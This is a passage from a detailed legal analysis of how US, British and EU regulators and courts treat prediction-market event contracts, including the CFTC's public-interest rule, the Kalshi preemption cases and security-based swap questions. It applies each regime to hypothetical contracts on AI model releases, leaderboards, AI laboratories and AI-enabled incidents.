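Under the final rule, as Gayed describes it, a contract involves an activity if its settlement depends on "an occurrence, extent of an occurrence, or contingency" in that activity. The CFTC's June proposal used the same test and gave examples. Those examples are the best available guide to how the agency thinks, but an exchange should check them against the final text before relying on them.

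A contract on whether one person will murder another involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court will convict a defendant of fraud does not, because entering a judgment is a lawful act. The CFTC treats government action the same way. A contract on a terrorist attack involves terrorism, but a contract on whether the Transportation Security Administration will tighten airport screening does not, even if fear of terrorism prompts the change.

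The June proposal would treat an activity as gaming only if it had three features: people typically take part for recreation or to entertain others, it has rules, and it produces measurable results that depend on participants' "luck, skill, or athletic ability during the activity". Football, chess and roulette qualify. Elections, the Nobel Prize and the Academy Awards do not, because voters or judges choose the winner on broader grounds. A contract on which AI system wins a chess tournament would therefore probably involve gaming. A contract on an AI system winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad is harder to classify. The CFTC counts the satisfaction of meeting a challenge as recreation, which fits the students who enter, but a laboratory would enter mainly to show what its system can do.

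Under the June proposal, the CFTC would also treat a contract as involving terrorism, assassination or war if that activity could bring about the event and the contract's terms did not exclude it. The proposal gave the example of a contract on whether the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro would be out of office by a certain date. That contract would involve assassination as written, but not if its terms limited it to causes such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death.

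This principle is hard to reconcile with another of the agency's examples. A war could stop oil tankers from passing through the Strait of Hormuz, yet the CFTC said that a contract on the volume of crude oil moving through the strait does not involve war. It said that a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities still work on a certain date does involve war, because an attack could disable them. The difference is probably that oil traffic is an ordinary commercial measurement, whereas a disabled nuclear facility suggests an attack. An exchange that wanted to cover AI-enabled cyberattacks indirectly could use the same distinction, since a contract on insurers' total payouts on cyber policies resembles the oil contract, while one on whether a named data center is still running resembles the Iran contract.

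Some economic contracts are exempt from the special rule. The statute excludes changes in the price or level of certain commodities, but it identifies them by citing "section 1a(2)(i)" of the Act, a provision that does not exist. The CFTC treats this as a drafting error and reads the citation as referring to the clause that covers interest rates, securities, inflation and other macroeconomic measures. On that reading, the special rule does not apply to a contract on the unemployment rate, even if AI has contributed to job losses.

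### How the CFTC weighs the public interest

When a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC compares its benefits with its risks. According to CoinLab, the benefits in the final rule include hedging and price discovery, and the risks include manipulation and insider trading. The rule also separates broad sports outcomes from individual actions in a game, where the risk of manipulation is higher.

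The June proposal grouped the general factors under three headings: how much useful information the price would provide, how trading might threaten the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange could administer the contract. It added further factors for each listed activity. For example, the CFTC considered contracts on games of pure chance likely to be contrary to the public interest. Appendix F, which the final rule adds to the agency's regulations, explains how the CFTC applies the factors. The June version included guidance on deciding whether a contract involves a listed activity.

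A review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days. The CFTC proposed this timetable in June:

| Day of the review | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 | Staff send the exchange a written statement of concerns |
| 30 | The exchange may respond and offer to change the contract or add safeguards |
| 60 | Staff may send the commissioners a recommendation, with a copy to the exchange |
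| 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
| 90 | The commissioners may bar the contract, with written reasons |

If the commissioners issue no order, trading can continue. The CFTC may ask an exchange to suspend a contract during the review, but the special rule gives it no power to require this. For example, an exchange could list a contract on March 1 that pays if an AI-enabled attack shuts down a power grid by May 31. If the CFTC opens its review on the last permitted day, March 11, it has until June 9 to decide, so the contract could trade and settle before the agency does.

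The CFTC can reduce its workload by reviewing similar contracts together and issuing one order for the group. An exchange that does not want to apply for formal approval can send CFTC staff a draft for comment, although the comments do not bind the agency.

### The proposal on retail marketing

On December 3, 2026, a day before it approved the rule on subjects, the CFTC proposed separate protections for retail traders. According to Gayed, the 226-page proposal would restrict advertising for prediction markets, undisclosed promotion by influencers, "risk-free" trading bonuses, displays that look like a bookmaker's odds, and the use of credit cards to fund accounts. An exchange might no longer be allowed, for example, to display the price of a 35-cent contract on a model release as +186, its equivalent in American betting odds. CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule*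 (2026) adds that the proposal covers direct clearing, in which retail customers deal with the clearinghouse without a broker, and that the public has 60 days to comment. The proposal would not change which AI questions an exchange may list, but it could reduce the number of casual traders who see them.

### Eight AI contracts under the rule

The CFTC's examples concern wars, trials, elections and sport, so applying them to AI takes some judgment. In the table, "CFTC example" means that the agency discussed a closely similar contract in June. "Inference" means that the answer comes from applying the rule's wording, or a more distant example, to a new case. Every answer in the last column is an inference.

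| Contract | Does settlement turn on a listed activity? | Basis | How the public-interest factors would weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a laboratory release its next model by March 31? | No. A launch is a lawful business decision. | Inference | The CFTC would not reach them |
| Whose model will lead the Arena leaderboard on January 31? | Probably not. Users' votes decide the ranking, and laboratories do not compete for recreation. | Inference from the treatment of prizes | The CFTC would probably not reach them. If it did, the risk of vote manipulation would count against the contract |
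| Will Congress require a license to train very large models by the end of 2027? | No. Passing a law is a lawful act of government. | Inference from the airport screening example | The CFTC would not reach them |
| Will the Commerce Department tighten its limits on AI chip exports by June 30? | No. The agency would be using its legal powers. | CFTC example: airport screening | The CFTC would not reach them |
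| Will attackers use AI to shut down a city's power grid this year? | Yes, terrorism or unlawful activity | CFTC example: a cyberattack on New York's electricity supply | Strongly against. Businesses could hedge, but attackers could profit |
| Will someone steal a leading AI model this year? | Yes, unlawful activity | Inference from the murder example | Probably against. A thief could trade first, and the laboratory might keep the theft secret |
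| Will an autonomous weapon kill a soldier in a named war? | Yes, war | CFTC example: a drone strike on Kyiv | Strongly against. Soldiers could trade on secret plans or act to win a bet |
| Will an accident with an AI system kill more than 1,000 people? | It depends on whether the terms rule out terrorism and war | CFTC example: Maduro leaving office | Uncertain. The price could be a useful warning, but investigators might take years to establish the cause |

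The four contracts at the top of the table avoid the special rule but must still satisfy the rest of the Act. Trading by employees who know a launch date is still just as much of a problem. Release dates are already an ordinary subject for event contracts, and the Congressional Research Service mentions listings on video game and album launches. Securities law may also apply to a contract on a company's finances.

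The CFTC considered safeguards for a similar insider problem in June 2010, when it approved contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. A large trader who controlled the release date, marketing budget or number of screens had to tell the exchange about decisions on those matters. Studios that traded had to set up internal firewalls, and their employees who compiled the revenue figures could not trade. An exchange could adapt these terms to a model launch by requiring laboratories to keep launch plans from anyone who trades on their behalf. The film contracts never opened. Within weeks, Congress removed box-office receipts from the Act's definition of a commodity, which otherwise excludes only onions. AI companies that disliked contracts on their products could ask Congress for a similar exclusion.

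Small changes in wording would change whether several of the contracts involve a restricted subject. "Will smugglers deliver banned AI chips to China?" involves unlawful activity, but "Will a court convict someone of smuggling them?" does not. A contract on whether a laboratory will break a state's AI safety law involves unlawful activity even if the breach is only a late report, because the special rule covers violations of any state law. A contract on whether the state will sue the laboratory does not. The CFTC does not count routine deployments and training as war, so an exchange could probably offer a contract on whether an army will deploy an autonomous drone on exercises.

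The power-grid contract shows an inconsistency in the June proposal, which describes terrorism as violent or destructive activity outside the United States but gives a cyberattack on New York as an example. The result is the same in practice, because an attack inside the country is unlawful anyway, but the inconsistency could matter for a disaster contract that does not specify the cause. The CFTC's principle for such contracts mentions terrorism, assassination and war, but not ordinary crime, so an exchange might argue that it does not cover a contract on deaths within the United States. The June text does not rule out that argument, though the CFTC would be unlikely to accept it for a mass killing.

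The accident contract is the most promising of the four harder cases. An exchange could limit it to failures of commercial AI systems and exclude war, terrorism and deliberate attacks. The price would then give no information about deliberate misuse, which many people would most want to know about. Contracts on human extinction fail even if they are lawful, because no one would be alive to collect the payout.

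### Objections to the rule and the CFTC's replies

Many critics wanted the CFTC to ban whole subjects. In April 2026, eight senators, including Jeffrey Merkley of Oregon, asked it to prohibit contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sport. The Pechanga Band of Indians argued that the Act already barred contracts involving the listed activities and that the agency should leave the 2011 regulation alone. The CFTC replied in June that Congress had written "may determine", which lets the agency permit a contract as well as refuse one. This reading is the more natural one, and it also lets the agency refuse every contract on an AI-enabled attack, as long as it gives reasons each time or deals with the contracts as a group.

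The argument about what Congress intended was more awkward for sport. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the special rule, told the Senate in 2010 that the CFTC should stop contracts that existed mainly for gambling, and gave the Super Bowl as an example. The CFTC answered that speeches by individual legislators are poor evidence of what a statute means. It then cited a letter Lincoln sent from her own consultancy in April 2026, which said the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value". By the CFTC's reasoning, the letter deserves even less weight than the speech, because she gave the speech just before the law passed and wrote the letter almost 16 years later. The letter is more useful on violent subjects, where she still thought the CFTC should prohibit contracts that refer directly to specific acts of terrorism, the assassination of named people, or military operations.

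Some commenters, including Kalshi and the advocacy group Better Markets, suggested defining gaming by features associated with gambling. The CFTC rejected this because, as Judge Cobb had reasoned, a definition based on staking money has no obvious limit. Its own definition depends only on the underlying activity, so betting on the Nobel Prize does not turn the prize into a game. By the same reasoning, heavy betting on the Arena leaderboard would not make the ranking gaming.

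The rule does little to stop a harmful contract from trading for a while. KPMG (2026) noted that exchanges could list contracts that the CFTC later finds contrary to the public interest. The CFTC called this inevitable because, under the statute Congress wrote, exchanges submit contracts before the agency judges them. After a ban, traders would have their positions closed out. That remedy is tolerable for most subjects, but with a contract on an attack, someone could buy "Yes" while it is still trading and then carry out the attack.

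Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accused industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the Act and burdening themselves with red tape. The proposed procedure gives the charge some support. The commissioners must analyze the relevant factors in writing and justify any departure from their earlier decisions before they can bar a contract, but they can let it trade by doing nothing. Staff also have only 10 days to open a review, and at the 2025 rate of about 1,600 new listings a year, roughly 44 contracts would be inside that window on any given day. The CFTC defends the procedure on the grounds that a ban wastes the exchange's investment and deprives traders of a way to hedge, so the exchange deserves a full hearing. It also expects clear factors to discourage exchanges from submitting doubtful contracts.

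Future courts and commissioners could undo much of this. Under a June 2024 Supreme Court decision, US judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an opponent of the rule could ask a court to read "involve" more broadly than Cobb did. A later commission could also start a new rulemaking, as Selig's did. Even when the CFTC doesn't object to a contract, many states claim the power to ban it as gambling.

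## Gambling law: Kalshi against the US states, and the rules in Britain and the European Union

Kalshi offered contracts on the climate, the economy, politics and popular culture before state gambling regulators paid it much attention. In January 2025, it certified its first contracts on sport, and within three months Nevada had ordered it to stop. Three federal appeals courts have since ruled on whether an exchange registered with the CFTC must obey state gambling law, one siding with Kalshi and two with the states. All three had to consider what the word "swap" means, so their rulings will help determine whether a state can also ban a contract on an AI model.

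### The lawsuits over sports contracts

Kalshi's customers can trade on who will win the Super Bowl, who will be picked first in the football draft, or which song will open the halftime show. They can also combine several predictions for a larger payout. According to the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), sport accounted for over 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue. The company advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".

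In March 2025, the Nevada Gaming Control Board demanded that Kalshi stop offering sports and election contracts in the state. The board considered Kalshi an unlicensed "sports pool", roughly a bookmaker, and threatened civil or criminal action. Kalshi sued, and a federal judge in Nevada granted it a preliminary injunction, a court order protecting it while the case continued. That October, the judge refused the same protection to another exchange, Crypto.com, because he had concluded that sports contracts were not swaps. He then withdrew Kalshi's injunction for the same reason.

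On August 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld his decision on sports contracts and sent the election contracts back for him to consider separately. In a companion ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2026) also upheld his refusal to grant Robinhood an injunction, so a broker that passes on an exchange's contracts runs a similar risk.

Kalshi did better in New Jersey, where a district judge granted it an injunction in April 2025 and the Third Circuit upheld the order by two votes to one on April 6, 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to hold that the Commodity Exchange Act preempts state gambling laws as applied to sports contracts on registered exchanges.

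Regulators in Ohio and Tennessee indicated that they would take enforcement action against Kalshi, which asked a federal court in each state to prevent it. The Tennessee judge agreed, but the Ohio judge refused. On September 25, the Sixth Circuit sided with the states in both appeals in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026).

None of these cases has reached a final judgment. The law firm Katten pointed out that the Third and Ninth Circuit rulings concerned preliminary injunctions, so the judges considered whether Kalshi was likely to win.

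### Whether a sports contract is a swap

The clause at issue covers payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi reads "event" to mean anything that happens, and argues that a team's victory has financial consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities.

The Third Circuit's majority accepted this reading, concluding that the result of a sports event "certainly can be associated" with such a consequence. One objection is that almost any bet would then be a swap, and Judge Jane Roth, who dissented, gave the example of a friendly neighborhood ping-pong match. The majority replied that the CFTC could use its regulatory power to exclude trivial cases.

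The Ninth Circuit thought this reply conceded the point, because the CFTC would need to exclude ping-pong matches only if Congress had included them. The judges also noted that Kalshi already offered contracts on table tennis. Another part of the Act troubled them more. It bars ordinary people from entering into a swap anywhere except on a registered exchange, so if a bet on the Las Vegas Raiders is a swap, everyone who places one at Caesars Sportsbook is breaking federal law.

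The appeals court read the clause narrowly to avoid that result. The Nevada judge had reasoned that the Super Bowl taking place was an event, but that a particular team winning it was an outcome. The appeals court agreed that people do not ordinarily call a team's victory an "event", but it found that dictionaries alone could not settle the question. It relied more on the rest of the definition, which mostly lists financial measures and instruments such as interest rates, currencies and securities. Businesses use swaps based on these to offset risks they already have, whereas the court said that sports contracts mostly create risk for ordinary consumers who had none before.

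The judges also approved the Nevada judge's reading of "associated with", which required an event to be "inherently" connected with a financial or economic consequence. Indirect effects, such as a sponsor's extra sales, did not count. They doubted that Congress would have used general words in a Wall Street reform law to transfer the regulation of sports gambling from the states to the CFTC. The Sixth Circuit likewise held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps.

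The distinction between events and outcomes is the weakest part of the states' case. "The Raiders win on Sunday" describes something that either happens or does not, and so does "the borrower misses a payment." North and colleagues point out that credit derivatives, which nobody doubts are swaps, can depend both on a missed payment and on whether the amount reaches a minimum. A strict rule excluding outcomes could therefore disrupt ordinary finance. The requirement of an inherent connection avoids that problem, but courts will have to decide how close the connection must be.

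Kalshi's earlier arguments also hurt its case. While defending its election contracts in 2024, the company told a court that a contract on the Super Bowl would involve gaming, and that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets. The Ninth Circuit quoted these statements and wrote that it agreed.

### Whether federal law displaces state gambling law

Federal law can displace state law in three ways. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it displaces state law. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room to regulate it. In conflict preemption, state law makes it impossible to comply with federal law or obstructs its purpose.

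According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Third Circuit held that "both field and conflict preemption apply". The CFTC's main example of a conflict is its rule on impartial access. As North and colleagues explain, the agency argues that an exchange cannot obey that rule and also turn away traders in a state that bans its contracts. In her dissent, Judge Roth argued that courts should presume that Congress leaves traditional state powers alone, and that regulating gambling is one of them.

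The Ninth Circuit took a middle position. It declined to apply Roth's presumption and held that the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction" expressly preempts state regulation of genuine swaps on registered exchanges. But it held that this preemption does not cover everything an exchange lists, and it rejected Kalshi's arguments that conflict and field preemption protect sports contracts.

It illustrated the point with life insurance. If Kalshi certified a life insurance policy as a swap and the CFTC did nothing, the states would not lose their power to regulate life insurance just because an exchange had filed a form. The example matters for AI contracts because exchanges also certify those themselves.

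The Sixth Circuit went further in the states' favor, holding that even if sports contracts were swaps, the Commodity Exchange Act would not expressly or impliedly preempt the gambling laws of Ohio and Tennessee. An exchange that wanted to sell AI contracts in those states could therefore convince a court that the contracts are swaps and still face a state ban.

| | Third Circuit | Ninth Circuit | Sixth Circuit |
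|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | April 6 | August 28 | September 25 |
| States in the circuit | New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware | Nevada, California, Arizona and six others | Ohio, Tennessee, Kentucky, Michigan |
| Are sports contracts swaps? | Probably yes | Probably not | Kalshi has not shown that they are |
| Does state gambling law apply to genuine swaps on a registered exchange? | No | No | Yes, at least in Ohio and Tennessee |

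The Ninth Circuit's second reason for ruling against Kalshi was that it read the 2011 version of Regulation 40.11 as an outright ban on contracts involving gaming. Judge Kenneth Lee agreed with the result but wrote separately that the statute itself seemed to give the CFTC a choice about gaming contracts. He saw no need to settle that question while the regulation barred them. He also described the Third Circuit's method as a "more literalist approach to textualism", according to the law firm Freshfields.

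The CFTC's December 2026 rule replaces the 2011 wording, so this second reason will no longer apply once the rule takes effect. Kalshi spokesperson Dani Lever said in ABC News' *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets* (2026) that the ruling had differed from the Third Circuit's because of a regulation that was being rewritten. That explains only part of the difference, because the court also held that sports contracts are probably not swaps, and a new Regulation 40.11 does not change the statutory definition of a swap.

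### Federal lawsuits and state prosecutions

The CFTC has taken the exchanges' side in court. On April 2, 2026, the agency and the Justice Department sued Connecticut, Illinois and Arizona to stop them from enforcing gambling laws against registered exchanges. North and colleagues report that the complaints relied on the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, the claim that Congress had occupied the whole field of derivatives regulation, and the impartial-access rule. The CFTC had earlier warned the Ninth Circuit that a ruling for Nevada could expose more than 3,000 event-based contracts on at least eight exchanges to state challenges.

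Arizona had gone furthest at that point. On March 17, its attorney general filed the first state criminal case against a CFTC-regulated prediction market, accusing Kalshi of running an unlicensed gambling business. The charges also covered bets on the 2028 presidential race and several Arizona elections. Kalshi's request for an injunction failed in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Will Return to Ninth Circuit, This Time Against Arizona* (2026). The federal government won an injunction on May 5, the first of its kind that the government itself had obtained, according to Law360 (2026). Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, so the August ruling gives the state a good argument against that injunction, at least for bets on sports.

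In late October, the CFTC sued Utah as well. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) reports that Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies a day later. Founders cannot treat a criminal conviction as a business expense, the way a company can treat a fine. Even an executive who was confident that AI contracts were lawful might not want to offer them in a state that prosecutes individuals.

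Other states have used civil lawsuits and legislation. New York sued Kalshi in the summer of 2026, arguing in large part that results on its market depend more on chance than on skill, and Connecticut sued in August. Minnesota passed a ban on prediction markets, but a federal court temporarily blocked it in July.

Congress could end much of the dispute. In March 2026, senators from both parties introduced the Prediction Markets Are Gambling Act, which would bar CFTC-regulated exchanges from listing sports and casino-style contracts. As North and colleagues describe it, the bill would not affect a contract on an AI model.

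### The CFTC's two rules on the definition of a swap

In October 2026, the CFTC tried to strengthen its legal position with a rule under which bets at licensed sportsbooks and casinos no longer count as swaps. The exclusion took effect on October 19 and follows the Third Circuit's suggestion that the agency could exclude cases it did not want to regulate. It also addresses the Ninth Circuit's concern that ordinary sportsbook bets would be swaps. A customer who bets on the Raiders at Caesars no longer enters into a swap under the CFTC's rules, but a customer who makes the same prediction on Kalshi still does.

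The states can reply that the statutory definition does not depend on whether the other side of the contract is a casino, as the Ninth Circuit had already observed. If the two bets are otherwise the same, it is hard to see why only one is associated with an economic consequence.

The CFTC also proposed to write its authority over event contracts into its regulations. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* says the proposal covers contracts on sports, politics and culture, and affirms the agency's view that the states have no authority over them. The short description does not mention technology, but a definition broad enough to include a song at a halftime show would presumably also cover the release of an AI model.

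Neither rule can settle the argument by itself, because a court can still decide that Congress meant something narrower. The Ninth Circuit refused to defer to the CFTC on the meaning of "gaming", and other courts may do the same on "swap". The rules do give judges the agency's reasoning to consider and exchanges something to cite.

### The petitions before the Supreme Court

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2, 2026 to review the Third Circuit's decision. As of early December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case. The docket in *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026) shows that Kalshi obtained two extensions and had until December 7 to respond. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia filed a joint brief, as did 145 tribes and tribal organizations, many of which have an interest in casinos. Briefs also came from the National Football League, the former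 CFTC chairman Gary Gensler and the former senator Christopher Dodd, after whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named.

Vladeck wrote that three petitions from the Third and Ninth Circuit cases were pending by November 9, and he thought the Supreme Court would eventually step in. According to Front Office Sports (2026), a CFTC spokesperson said the split needed a Supreme Court decision. The justices could still wait for a case with a final judgment, or for the Fourth Circuit to rule on a dispute between Kalshi and Maryland that it heard in May. If they accept a petition by mid-January, they could probably hear the case in the spring and rule by the summer of 2027.

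Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of the three petitions would not let the Court reach express preemption, which would leave the dispute half resolved. The wording of New Jersey's question could also limit the ruling's relevance to AI contracts. Dorson (2026) reports that the state asks whether the Dodd-Frank Act stopped states from regulating "sports bets" on CFTC-registered markets. The Court could answer by interpreting "event" and "associated with", which would apply to every contract. But it could instead rely on the long history of state control over sports gambling, which would give little guidance on a contract about an AI model.

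### Three AI contracts under the competing definitions

No appeals court has ruled on an AI contract, so any answer has to come from applying the rulings on sports contracts. Under the Third Circuit's reading, nearly every AI question would pass, because a court need only find that the event *can* have a financial, economic or commercial consequence. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, some AI questions would pass and others would not.

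**A model release.** A contract on "Will the laboratory release its next model by March 31?" has a good chance of qualifying as a swap even under the narrow reading. A launch is an event in ordinary speech, and putting a product on sale is itself a commercial act, whereas a football result affects a sponsor's sales only through a chain of later effects. Some buyers would also have a risk to offset. A software company that has promised customers features built on the new model loses money if the launch slips, and it could buy "No" contracts as partial insurance. The argument is weaker for a free research preview that nobody expects to earn money.

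A contract on a leaderboard rank, such as "Whose model will lead the Arena leaderboard on January 31?", is much more exposed to state gambling law. It looks like a bet on which team will finish top of the league, and a state would describe it that way. A high rank may attract customers and investors, but the Nevada judge refused to count such downstream consequences. An exchange could try the separate clause on options based on "quantitative measures", since the ranking comes from numerical scores. But a court that reads the definition as mostly a list of financial instruments would probably want a measure more closely connected to money.

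**A mathematical theorem.** "Will an AI system prove a named conjecture by 2028?" does not look like a sports bet, but a proof has no inherent commercial consequence. Consequences might come later, if the proof leads to a better algorithm or wins the AI's developer more business. A conjecture about the security of an encryption method would be a better candidate, because banks and online shops depend on encryption. Even then, somebody would usually have to turn the proof into a working attack before anyone lost money.

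So the contract on a theorem, which might give the public useful information about AI research, could have less federal protection than a contract on a launch date that insiders already know. An exchange could try to improve its position by asking about economic measures, such as the hourly price of renting AI chips, the revenue of the AI industry or the unemployment rate. These fit well with the interest rates and indices in the statute.

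The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could also support a more favorable ruling on AI contracts. Its judges repeatedly emphasized the special history of sports gambling, on which Congress has legislated several times. No comparable body of law covers bets about software. But the court also relied on a dictionary definition of a wager as money risked on an uncertain event, and the 35-cent release contract fits that definition.

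The Nevada judge's next ruling on election contracts should give a better indication of how courts will treat AI contracts, because elections, like AI milestones, are not games and have real but spread-out economic effects. If he decides that control of Congress is inherently connected with economic consequences, contracts on AI laws and major model releases should qualify fairly easily. Otherwise, exchanges would have reason to worry about most of their AI listings in the western states.

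### How far state gambling laws reach

If a contract does not meet the definition of a swap, or if a court follows the Sixth Circuit, state law determines whether people may trade it. Many gambling statutes are broad enough to cover contracts on AI. New York's Penal Law defines gambling to include risking something of value on "a future contingent event not under his control or influence", and New Jersey and Washington State use almost the same words. Nevada's gaming board described Kalshi's business as a system for wagering on "sporting events and other events". California, where several leading AI laboratories are headquartered, prohibits holding stakes on any "unknown or contingent event whatsoever" (Penal Code section 337a).

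These laws have no test of economic consequence, so they treat the release, the leaderboard and the theorem alike. New York's definition of gambling covers bets on future events outside the bettor's "control or influence", so it may not cover a laboratory manager who controls a launch date and bets on it, although an exchange should especially want to exclude that manager.

Some states define gambling more narrowly, in terms of games, contests or chance. A state with such a law could argue that the leaderboard is a contest between AI systems, but it would be harder to fit a model release into the definition. New York's claim that results on Kalshi depend more on chance than on skill would also be open to dispute for a model release, since someone who follows a laboratory's hiring, computing capacity and past schedule can estimate a launch date better than a casual bettor.

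State enforcement has focused on sports and, in Nevada and Arizona, elections. No state is known to have singled out an AI contract. Minnesota's ban and New York's lawsuit come closest, because they target prediction markets generally rather than one sport or race. Regulators have little reason to spend time on AI questions while sports contracts bring in nearly all of Kalshi's revenue.

That concentration means the legal dispute over sports contracts also indirectly threatens real-money markets on AI questions. An exchange that lost its sports business in half the country would have much less money to support thinly traded AI contracts. It might also leave a hostile state altogether instead of removing only the disputed contracts.

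### Britain: a bet unless it is an investment

British law uses a much broader definition. Under section 9 of the Gambling Act 2005, a bet can concern the outcome of a race, competition or other event, the likelihood of anything occurring, or "whether anything is or is not true". This definition covers all three AI contracts. The last phrase also covers a wager on whether a mathematical conjecture is true, even if the wager doesn't mention a proof or a date.

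In Great Britain, a company that lets people bet against one another is a "betting intermediary" and needs an operating license from the Gambling Commission. Betfair, a large betting exchange, operates under such a license and has offered political markets for many years. Since 2014, foreign companies that serve British customers online have also needed a license. A licensed exchange could in principle offer a contract on the release of an AI model without having to show that the release has economic consequences.

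Section 10 of the Gambling Act excludes bets that financial law already regulates from the definition of a bet, so the two systems do not normally overlap. Financial law covers "contracts for differences", which produce a gain or loss from fluctuations in the price of property, an index or another factor named in the contract. It almost certainly covers a contract on whether an AI chipmaker's shares will close above a stated price. It probably does not cover a contract on whether a laboratory will release a model, because a release is a single event and does not fluctuate. A leaderboard score does fluctuate, so a contract on whether a model's score will pass a fixed number is harder to classify than one on which model will rank first.

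In Britain, an exchange that wants to sell AI contracts to ordinary customers would do better to call them bets than financial products. In April 2019, the Financial Conduct Authority permanently banned firms from selling binary options to retail consumers. A binary option pays a fixed amount if a condition is met and nothing otherwise, exactly as an event contract does. Kalshi argues in the United States that its products are derivatives so that it can sell them to the public, but if they were treated as derivatives in Britain, it could not sell them to retail consumers.

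### The European Union: one financial rule, many gambling laws

The European Union has common rules on financial instruments but leaves gambling mostly to its member states. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, banned the sale of binary options to retail customers in July 2018. ESMA could only impose a temporary ban, which ended a year later, after most national regulators had adopted permanent versions.

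Whether the ban covers an AI contract depends on the event that triggers payment. The list of financial instruments in MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, includes derivatives based on securities, interest rates, inflation and "other official economic statistics". A yes-or-no contract on an AI company's share price is therefore likely to be banned for retail customers, and one on the unemployment rate may well be too. The directive also has an open category for other "measures", and the 2017 regulation that spells it out includes items such as storage capacity, physical variables and measures of price or trading volume. A model's place in a ranking, a theorem and a launch date do not closely resemble these. Contracts on them are more likely to count as gambling, though national regulators may disagree in borderline cases.

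If an AI contract is classed as a bet, there may be no license available for it. In France, online betting licenses cover sports and horse racing, so there is no obvious license for a market on model releases. Germany's gambling treaty likewise permits sports and horse betting but has no general category for bets on news or technology. An exchange in these countries could find that its AI contracts are not financial enough to count as investments but also cannot be licensed as bets.

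National gambling rules have repeatedly restricted access to Polymarket. The site blocked French traders in November 2024, after France's gambling regulator began to examine its markets on the US election. In the same month Switzerland, which is outside the EU, added it to its list of blocked gambling sites. Poland, Belgium and Singapore restricted it by January 2025, Romania blacklisted it in October 2025, and Hungary and Portugal followed in January 2026. Polymarket's documentation has also listed Britain, Germany and Italy among the countries whose users may not trade. The authorities objected mainly to unlicensed gambling, often on elections, but they blocked the whole site, so its AI markets became unavailable too.

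## Contracts on AI companies and the reach of securities law

Exchanges in the United States defend themselves against state gambling laws by arguing that their contracts are swaps. This argument can hurt them when a contract concerns a single company, because some of these contracts are security-based swaps, which the SEC regulates. A CFTC license does not allow an exchange to sell those to the public. The risk is greatest for contracts on an AI laboratory's revenue, stock market listing or value. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and OpenAI had not done so by early December, so the two laboratories are examples of how the law treats public and private companies.

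### When a swap becomes a security-based swap

Under the Securities Exchange Act, a security-based swap must meet the general definition of a swap and be based on a single security or loan, a narrow index of securities, or certain company events. Bradley's *Is The SEC Entering Fight Over Prediction Market Oversight?* (2026) sets out the clause on company events, which covers "an event relating to a single issuer of a security", but only if the event "directly affects the financial statements, financial condition, or financial obligations of the ...". Bankruptcy clearly meets this test because it changes what the company can pay its creditors.

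A private company counts as an issuer once it has issued shares or bonds, according to *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement*, a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. The clause therefore covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. The post takes "directly" to mean a close connection, not a large effect. Oil prices can greatly affect an airline's profits, but only indirectly, while even a minor event in the airline's own finances affects the airline directly.

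Under this definition, an exchange that meets the Ninth Circuit's narrow test by showing that a model launch is inherently commercial also gives the SEC a good argument for claiming jurisdiction over the contract. The exchange could instead stress the launch's effects on the laboratory's customers and competitors. Those effects help make the contract a swap, but only effects on the issuer can make it a security-based swap.

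### What the classification means for customers

Institutions and very wealthy people can trade security-based swaps privately. For everyone else, the Dodd-Frank Act sets two conditions, according to *Prediction Markets and The Security-Based Swap Question* by the law firm Seward & Kissel. The offer needs an effective registration statement, which is a disclosure document filed with the SEC, and the trade must generally take place on a national securities exchange. If Kalshi sold contracts on "Will OpenAI list its shares by December 31, 2027?" and they were security-based swaps, ordinary buyers could not lawfully buy them there.

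The SEC has enforced these conditions against small operators. In 2015, it fined Sand Hill Exchange, a start-up that let the public trade contracts on the value of private technology companies. It later acted against Forcerank, which ran paid contests on how shares would perform. A website that sold contracts on OpenAI's valuation to the public today would closely resemble Sand Hill.

The classification also affects an exchange's dispute with the states. The CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction does not extend to ordinary security-based swaps, so CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that states could apply their own laws to company contracts that exchanges have wrongly certified as CFTC swaps. A securities exchange would have better protection because Section 28 of the Securities Exchange Act generally prevents state wagering laws from invalidating options and other securities that the Act covers. An option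 on an AI company's revenue could therefore be safer from Nevada's regulators than a Kalshi contract on the company's next model.

### Five contracts on Anthropic and OpenAI

No court has applied the definition to an AI laboratory. The answers below come from the statute's wording and the arguments of lawyers who have studied similar contracts.

| Contract | Does it belong to the SEC? | What the answer depends on |
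|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic report revenue above $25 billion for the quarter? | Almost certainly | Revenue is an entry in the financial statements |
| Will Anthropic's market value be above $2 trillion on June 30? | Almost certainly | The contract follows the price of one company's shares |
| Will OpenAI list its shares by December 31, 2027? | Probably | Whether the listing brings in new money |
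| Will OpenAI release its next flagship model by March 31? | Arguable | How close a launch is to the sales that follow |
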